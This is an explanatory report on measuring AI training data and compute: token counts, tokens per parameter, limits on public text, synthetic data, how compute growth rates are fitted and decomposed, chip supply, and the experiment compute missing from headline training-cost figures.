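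The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers its developers compared with their own. K2-Horizon's smallest model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, compared with 250,000 for the larger models, so it needs more tokens for the same text. The team therefore gave it a window of 40,000 tokens in one training stage, where the larger models had 32,000. If the same ratio holds for all its training text, its 5.0 trillion tokens would be about 4 trillion with the larger models' tokenizer.

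Counting bytes of text would avoid this problem, but a figure in terabytes may measure the encoded tokens instead of the original text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts the 8 trillion pretraining tokens of SmolLM3, a small open model, into 32 terabytes by allowing four bytes to store each token's number in the vocabulary.

A count also depends on which training stages it includes. After pretraining SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens, its developers used another 3.2 trillion in mid-training, a stage before post-training that uses more carefully selected text. Its total is therefore 8 or 11.2 trillion. For K2-Horizon's largest model, mid-training added only 1.9 trillion tokens to the 15.1 trillion used in pretraining.

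Token counts also include material other than ordinary prose. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives a combined count of about 15 trillion text and image tokens. The K2-Horizon team developed its final data mixes from an earlier one in which 37% of the tokens were web text and 13% were source code. Another 41% were mathematics, programming tasks, plans and arguments, most of them written by other models. In Epoch AI's table, some image models are also labeled "Language", and their entries count pictures. Anyone fitting a trend in tokens has to remove those entries first.

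### Why small models get so much text

Most recent models were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio. For DeepSeek's two mixture-of-experts models, the table counts only the parameters used on each token.

| Model | Parameters used | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 40 |
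| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 22 trillion | 5,800 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and by that measure its ratio is 21, almost exactly the Chinchilla rule.

Developers exceed the compute-optimal Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters because smaller models need less compute to run, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, they train leading models at up to 100 times that ratio for this reason. The savings apply to both ordinary use and reinforcement learning.

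Training K2-Horizon's 3.7B model took 6 × 3.775 billion parameters × 22 trillion tokens, or 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Chinchilla. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.07 for it. By the same formula, a compute-optimal model would reach that loss with 18.5 billion parameters and 364 billion tokens, using only 4.0 × 10²² FLOP. The small model therefore takes about 12 times as much compute to train, but only about a fifth as much to run. It saves 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it processes, which offsets the extra 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training after about 16 trillion tokens of use.

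This calculation is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on at most 500 billion tokens of different text, and 22 trillion is 44 times that. Developers also have reasons other than saving compute to train small models on more text. The K2-Horizon team designed its 3.7B and 7B models for consumer hardware, where memory limits the number of parameters however little compute a larger model would take to train. This practice has limits because, under the formula, almost nine-tenths of the small model's reducible loss comes from its size, and more text cannot remove that part.

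Training beyond the compute-optimal ratio has made token counts grow much faster than parameter counts. Chinchilla and Llama 3-70B both have 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on eleven times as many tokens two years later. From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V3, the number of parameters used on each token fell from 175 billion to 37 billion, while the number of training tokens rose by a factor of 49. Compute rose about tenfold, which under the compute-optimal rule would have meant roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. A token count is therefore a poor guide to a model's size. K2-Horizon's 3.7B model processed 22 trillion tokens in pretraining, while the 375B flagship processed only 15.1 trillion.

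### How much public text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They projected the growth of both this stock and training sets, and their median estimate for when the two would meet is 2028. A single training run would then use around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The difference between 300 and 400 trillion is small given how uncertain any such total is.

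Those two figures for 2028 reveal an assumption. Dividing 5 × 10²⁸ by 6 × 400 trillion gives a model of 21 trillion parameters, or 19 tokens per parameter, so the projection follows the compute-optimal rule. With r tokens per parameter, the compute needed to process D tokens is

C = 6 × D² / r

so a higher ratio uses up the same text with less compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run would need only about 10²⁸ FLOP to get through 400 trillion tokens. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, developers reach that level about a year earlier.

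The same formula can be used to estimate how many tokens undisclosed runs might have used. If OpenAI had spent all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining, a ratio of 20 would imply 56 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 670 would imply about 320 trillion, more than the whole estimated stock. The true number is probably lower than 320 trillion, since reinforcement learning takes part of the compute and some of the tokens may be repeats or synthetic. Outsiders still cannot rule out that a closed developer has already come close to using the whole stock.

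The open-weight developers' training sets are only about a tenth of the stock, yet some of these developers already describe a shortage. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), which reports on a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, calls high-quality human data increasingly limited. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges, though this is not a measurement, that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining. K2-Horizon's filtering shows how good data can be scarce even when text is plentiful. Only 28% of the tokens in its web collection reached the top two tiers.

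### Repeating text and generating more

A developer who wants more training tokens than its best text provides can train on that text several times. Reaching 22 trillion tokens would take nearly 12 passes over K2-Horizon's top two web tiers alone, or a little over three passes over the whole collection, whose average quality is lower.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay says that large models do better with a larger dataset of lower average quality than with dozens of passes over strictly filtered text. Small models have less room for what they learn, so careful selection helps them more. The essay gives no figures for the effect of repetition, and its experiments stop at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it does not show how many passes a leading model can make before further passes lose much of their value.

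The other option is synthetic text, which existing models write. It makes up about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens. For mathematics, the team started with 250 million problems, over 80% of them generated by simple programs. A Qwen3 model wrote 800 billion tokens of solutions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then rewrote these solutions as study guides (566 billion tokens) and dialogues (1.5 trillion). The solutions and rewrites total 2.9 trillion tokens, 3.6 times the length of the solutions alone, although the rewriting added no new problems.

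Much of the remaining synthetic text also derives from human writing. The team collected about 6 million questions, searched an index of 994 million web documents for relevant ones, and had gpt-oss-120b write texts such as lesson plans and legal memoranda from the results. This produced 3.2 trillion tokens. Such text can spell out connections scattered over many pages, but it is not an independent addition to human knowledge.

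Generated text easily becomes repetitive. When the team asked for programming tasks, 73% of them ended by wishing the solver good luck, and the team had to remove these endings. To find less obvious patterns, it compressed samples of the text, because repetitive text compresses better. An early version of its document-based texts was clearly more repetitive than natural writing, but the final version came close to ordinary web text. Compression cannot detect false statements, though, and the team left most of the synthetic text unchecked. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, so discarding it would do more harm than keeping the error. This is plausible for isolated errors, but less so for mistakes the generating model makes repeatedly.

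*K2-Horizon* attributes its largest gains to new and varied data, most of it synthetic, but its comparison of three mixes suggests that web text becomes more valuable as models grow. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with the most instruction-style data scored best, averaging 40.5 on 13 tests against 36.6 for the mix with the most web text. At 31 billion parameters, the team predicted the reverse, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The team extrapolated this prediction from small runs to about 340 times as many tokens. The comparison also does not separate human from synthetic text, because the web portion includes rewritten pages.

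Forethought reports that training on purely synthetic text often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human writing. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay lists as an open question whether developers get more from a small, excellent corpus by expanding it with synthetic text or by repeating it.

All 22 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens count toward its training compute, but an estimate of how much human text is left has to exclude synthetic and repeated tokens. That leaves at most 12 trillion tokens, or about 4% of the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

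## Fitting a growth rate and splitting it into its causes

The simplest estimate of a growth rate needs two models and the time between them. The usual starting point is AlexNet, a 2012 program from the University of Toronto. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimates its training compute by two methods. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Chip time, for two graphics chips that ran for five to six days at an assumed 33% utilisation, gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 14 years after AlexNet, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two billion times as much:

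growth per year = (9.4 × 10²⁶ / 4.7 × 10¹⁷)^(1/14) = 4.6

Over such a long period, a bad estimate at one end has little effect on the growth rate. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is wrong by a factor of three, the rate is 4.3 or 5.0, depending on the direction of the error. A tenfold error would make it 3.9 or 5.4.

The choice of models can matter as much. AlexNet classified photographs, so this calculation compares an image model with a language model. Epoch AI lists a language model from RWTH Aachen University that appeared in the same month as AlexNet and used only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Starting from that model gives a growth rate of 5.9 times a year. Starting from DistBelief NNLM, a language model that appeared four months later and used 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, gives 4.2. Changing the end point also changes the rate, which is 5.1 from AlexNet to Grok 4 (July 2025).

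### Fitting a line to many models

To depend less on individual models, researchers fit a line to many of them. They plot the logarithm of each model's compute (y) against its publication date in years (t) and choose the straight line that minimises the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. With logarithms to base 10, b is in orders of magnitude a year and the yearly growth factor is 10^b. Three OpenAI models, with Epoch AI's compute estimates, are enough to show the arithmetic.

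| Model | Date | Compute (FLOP) | Logarithm | Date minus average | Logarithm minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020.41 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | −2.51 | −1.55 |
| GPT-4 | 2023.20 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025.16 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 26.32 | 2.24 | 1.28 |

The products of the last two columns add up to 6.84, and the squares of the values in the date column add up to 11.40. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, which is a growth factor of 4.0 a year.

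Epoch AI does the same with 428 notable models published since 2010. Its summary puts growth at 4.4 times a year, but the results table on the same page gives 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Publication date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The rest is the spread among models of about the same age. Within one three-month period in 2017, the list includes a model that used 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and another that used 8.4 × 10²⁰. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty this scatter creates in the slope, but not for missing models or disagreement over which models to include.

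### Published rates and why they differ

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiled compute estimates for 123 milestone models going back to 1952. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the rate of chip improvement, and about every six months afterwards. Epoch AI has since updated the analysis with more models, and its current headline rate is fivefold growth per year for leading language models since 2020 (*Trends in AI*).

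| Source | Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known results that used a lot of compute | 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models only | 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
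| Epoch AI | Ten largest at time of release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5 | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.4 or 4.7 | 5.6 or 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |

The growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, did not last. If training compute had kept growing at that rate from AlexNet to September 2026, it would have reached 3.5 × 10³² FLOP, about 370,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but it also thought it was a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon.

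Most of the gap between the growth rates from OpenAI and from Sevilla and colleagues exists because they cover different periods. When limited to 2012–2017, the larger dataset also shows a doubling about every 3.7 months. Both datasets show fast growth over those years, but it depended heavily on a few DeepMind systems that learned to play the board game Go.

OpenAI's analysis ended with AlphaGo Zero, which supposedly took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 200 times less. With the newer figure, compute grew 4.2 times a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, rather than about 12 times. The difference probably comes from the games that the system played against itself to produce training data. Epoch AI says these games took up most of the system's compute, and the lower figure may leave them out.

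The same entry can also make growth appear to slow. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Lyzhov, which concluded that growth had stalled after 2018 because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. By the newer figure, GPT-3 needed about 480 times as much, and growth between the two was more than tenfold a year. Refitting the line without the most extreme models is therefore a useful check on any apparent break in a trend. Epoch AI did this for the ten largest models at any given time and found that compute had grown 4.2 times a year since 2018 without two of the AlphaGo systems, and 3.3 times a year with them.

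The growth rate also depends on which models count as leading. Sevilla and colleagues treated large-scale models as a separate trend, which made those models' growth look slow. They chose the models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI later counted a model as leading if it was among the ten largest at the time of its release. This rule is easier for others to apply, and changing the number ten makes fairly little difference to the result.

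The compute used to train language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year in the seven years after 2017 because it started far below what image and game-playing systems already used. Developers of language models could catch up by using as much compute as others already did. They had caught up by about mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and growth among the largest language models then slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. Because the 9.5 figure includes this catch-up, it correctly describes those seven years but is a bad basis for a forecast.

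Epoch AI also compared a single straight line with a line that bends once and a line that both bends and jumps at the break. It scored them with the Bayesian information criterion, which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so a lower score is better. For the ten largest models, excluding the two AlphaGo systems, the straight line scored 222, the bent line 202 and the line with a jump 203. These scores are clear evidence for some kind of break around 2018, but the last two are too close to choose between the bent line, which puts recent growth at 4.2 times a year, and the line with a jump, which puts it at 4.8.

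A fairer way to test a growth rate is to predict the compute of a model that was not used to fit it. With data up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have found that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these two rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within that range, but the two predictions differ by a factor of almost nine after less than three years.

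Some published rates are wrong. A Longterm Wiki page lists growth of 100,000 times a year for training compute and 199.5 times a year for the computing power of Nvidia's chips. At the first rate, a successor to GPT-3 trained a year later would have needed more compute than any model has used since. Epoch AI's rates for the same quantities are 5 and 2.3 times a year. The wiki's figures equal 10⁵ and 10^2.3, so a person or program apparently mistook yearly growth factors for orders of magnitude.

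### Missing models and the drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

About half of all notable models have no compute estimate, and the gaps are concentrated among recent leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The effect on a fitted growth rate depends on how much compute the missing models used. If a line is fitted to six years of evenly spaced models, and the true average compute for the last two years is twice the average of the available estimates, the corrected slope is higher by 0.067 orders of magnitude a year. An annual growth factor of 5.0 then becomes 5.8. If the true average is half that of the available estimates, the factor becomes 4.3.

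The missing models are not necessarily the largest, as GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's shift from scaling pretraining to scaling post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that, by a rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance.

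Epoch AI illustrates the saving with invented but plausible amounts. A developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million respectively. OpenAI could therefore improve on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked time, computing power for tests, and suitable training problems. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. These are inferences from outside the company, but they fit the timing.

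The saving could not last long because post-training compute had been growing by as much as ten times every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute reaches 100% after eight months, and increasing it further then takes as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 4.5 times higher than the one for GPT-4.5, so the prediction appears to have been right.

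No reliable figure exists for GPT-5's training compute, but the small fit above shows how such a model affects a trend. For illustration, we assume that GPT-5 took three times the compute of GPT-4, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| OpenAI models in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 | 4.0 |
| The same three and GPT-5 | 3.1 |
| The same three and GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 |
| All five | 3.3 |

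GPT-5 lowers the rate by almost a quarter when it is the latest point, and by less than a tenth once GPT-6 Astra follows it. In a fit to hundreds of models, a single one would hardly matter, but the recent end of the trend would bend if most developers made the same change at the same time. Epoch AI observes that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, while the largest training runs, which often did not produce the best models, grew about fivefold a year.

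Even among the largest known runs, compute has recently grown more slowly than the headline rate. OpenAI used to increase compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, two generations later, compute grew about 45-fold in three and a half years, or by a factor of 3.0 a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year.

Part of this gap comes from starting at GPT-3, which used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier language model and was well above the trend. Part may come from larger, undisclosed runs. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for leading language models. On present evidence, GPT-6 Astra fits the lower half of that interval better than the upper half.

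### Money and better chips

Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations that each dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5 times a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

This is close to the fitted rate of 5. Because growth factors multiply, comparing their contributions requires logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 3.5 is 76% of the total, so rising spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for a quarter.

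The agreement is partly luck. The chip figure starts in 2023, three years later than the compute trend, and has a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar also improved unevenly, rising only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's analysis of quarterly sales. With spending growing 3.5 times a year throughout, compute would have grown 3.7 times a year in the first period and 7 times a year in the second.

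A longer comparison supports the average. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also growth of 1.49 times a year over nine years.

The units do not match, however. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, whereas training compute counts them equally. The simple product therefore misses the extra FLOP that developers gain by moving to shorter formats. It also relies on peak speeds and on chip prices that exclude servers and networks.

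### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The chip-time formula also divides the growth into more chips, faster chips and more time. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading run has grown 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times, and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. Their product is 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly for the same period. The figures differ because many models lack one or more of the three measurements, so each rate comes from a different set of models. For models with all three, the combined rate is 4.3. Utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but the evidence is limited.

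On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth in compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown more slowly for leading language models since 2020, at 1.4 times a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, longer runs would account for about a fifth of the growth.

A longer run costs more, so the factor of 3.5 for spending already includes the factor of 1.4 for run length. Multiplying 1.4 by the factors for money and chips, which gives 7.3, would count that growth twice. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5, the factor by which the value of the hardware in use at any moment grows each year.

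### How long a run can usefully last

A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and methods of that day. Waiting would give access to better ones but leave less time to train before the planned release. If chips and software together improve at a continuous rate r, a run that starts L years before release produces a result proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

The first factor is the benefit of training longer and the second is the cost of starting with older technology. The product is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI takes software progress as 3 times a year and hardware improvement as 1.35 times a year, so the best length in months is

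12 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 8.6

A longer run would produce a worse model on the release date than a shorter run started later. The best length depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which is hard to measure. It is 12 months if software improves by a factor of 2 each year, and under 6 months if it improves by a factor of 6. If growing budgets count as another reason to wait, the best length falls to about 4½ months. Epoch AI gives this less weight because a developer can add new chips during a run.

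If training runs keep lengthening at the present rate, leading runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If GPT-6 Astra's run took about 109 days, as the estimate at 40% utilisation implies, and runs lengthen from there by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would not reach the limit until 2029.

Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 unless developers expand their clusters faster. They have room to do so in the near term. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. A 100-day run on all of it at 40% utilisation would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every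 seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. If runs also got 1.4 times longer each year, this would support growth in training compute of 4.6 times a year. Over a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, which would support only 3.5 times a year with the same increase in run length.

### How many chips the world makes

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

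Other supply figures differ because they measure total available capacity, the accumulated stock of chips, rather than current sales. Epoch AI estimates that this stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and that the stock of Nvidia chips alone has grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge like the one in 2023. But if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will approach the same rate.

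A single training run still uses only a small share of this supply. At their 16-bit peak speed, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s, little more than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Training runs could therefore grow faster than chip production for years before they used most of the world's chips. But developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so the tighter limit is on a company's total chip use.

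Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the chips in operation. If they start at 20% and their stock keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 100% after 5.6 years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5 times a year, their share would reach 100% after 3.4 years.

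In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending in 2026 was still growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Spending does not translate directly into computing power, though, because prices change. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a dollar rented less compute, even as new chips offered more performance for their purchase price.

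When the leading companies can no longer take chips from other users, their growth will depend on how many more the industry builds. For their compute to keep growing 4 times a year while chips improve 1.49 times a year, annual investment would have to grow 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that pace, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present economic output. Without extraordinary economic growth, the companies' compute would have to grow more slowly, though even constant investment would add new and better chips each year.

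## Finding the computing power that headline figures leave out

Developers use their chips to run experiments, generate training data and answer customers' questions, as well as for final training runs. A figure for the final run alone therefore understates the computing power used to develop a model, and it can make a new method look more efficient than it is.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

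In the best-known example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of each stage by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

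DeepSeek said that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one component of a method to measure how much that component contributes.

The number of chip-hours is more certain than the dollar cost. It is consistent with the operation count, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict a similar number, about 2.5 million. But that paper puts the cost of its chip-hours at only $2.9 million, or $1.16 each.

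When the model appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is correct if "train" means only the final training run. A month later, "$6M" had become the headline figure for the cost of the whole model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called this wrong and compared it to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the entire product.

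Outside estimates of the missing compute vary with what they include. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, by a researcher who builds open models at the institute Ai2, puts the pretraining experiments at two to four times the reported compute. Adding them to the final run gives 8.4 to 13.9 million chip-hours, or $17–28 million at DeepSeek's price per chip-hour. The estimate is a judgement based on laboratories' common practice of testing ideas in thousands of small runs, not on DeepSeek's records. Post-training also needs trial runs. The same researcher's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for its Tülu 3 model.

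Some much larger published figures cover the whole company rather than one model. Interconnects estimates that DeepSeek's operations cost about $500 million a year, and Patel and colleagues put its total server spending at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shares its chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, uses them for several models and for serving customers, and can keep them for years. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. These could supply 175 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's reported training would take 1.6% of that.

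Academic papers also leave out experiments, and few report how much computing power those experiments used. One that does is *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on models that pass text through the same layers several times. The 16 models in its main comparison took about 3,700 chip-hours, and experiments left out of the paper took another 7,000. The most expensive single model took 620 chip-hours, or 6% of the project's total.

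### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated what share of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. According to press reports of investor documents, OpenAI's compute costs were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025.

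The final runs came to about $500 million, or a tenth of the total. Most of that was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives roughly $390 million. The top of each range gives $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere, but the final runs' exact share is uncertain. For example, if OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share falls from 9.6% to 8%.

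In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
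| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. If V3's $5.6 million was also between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's spending on R&D compute, the total would be $25–58 million. The estimate from Interconnects is somewhat lower, but it leaves out DeepSeek's other projects.

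MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated final-run spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share is at least 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to test this.

These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 17.5% of the operations instead of 9.6%. Multiplying a final run's FLOP by ten to estimate the total would then give a figure almost twice as high as the true one.

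Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes one of its reasons, that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research from 13 to 20 July. Within the R&D that AI itself carries out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because they leave out work that improves safety and capability together, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

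These percentages separate safety research from other R&D, not final runs from experiments, so they cannot be used to check the estimate of a tenth. A single week would also be a poor basis for checking it, since the split between final runs and experiments depends on whether a large run is under way.

Anthropic's financial figures help in estimating its total compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

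### Computing spent on generating text

At 2 FLOP per parameter for generating a token and 6 for training on it, a generator that uses M parameters and a learner that uses N give

generation compute / training compute = M / (3 × N)

A generator three times the learner's size doubles the compute for each synthetic token. If the developer keeps only one answer in five, generating each token it keeps takes five times as much compute.

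For the K2-Horizon models, gpt-oss-120b generated about 5.3 trillion tokens of training text. It uses only about 5.1 billion parameters per token, so generating the text took 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the compute for processing its input. That is 11% of the compute used to train the 3.7B model and 1.3% of the compute used to train the 32B model. Generating the same text with Llama 3.1-405B would have taken 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as training the 32B model.

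Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because it involves a lot of generation, which leaves chips idle more often. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Their appendix instead gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, which would roughly triple its estimated cost.

Generating synthetic data may become a large use of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 20% of its compute for synthetic data and 35% for experiments, though these figures are part of a scenario, not measurements.

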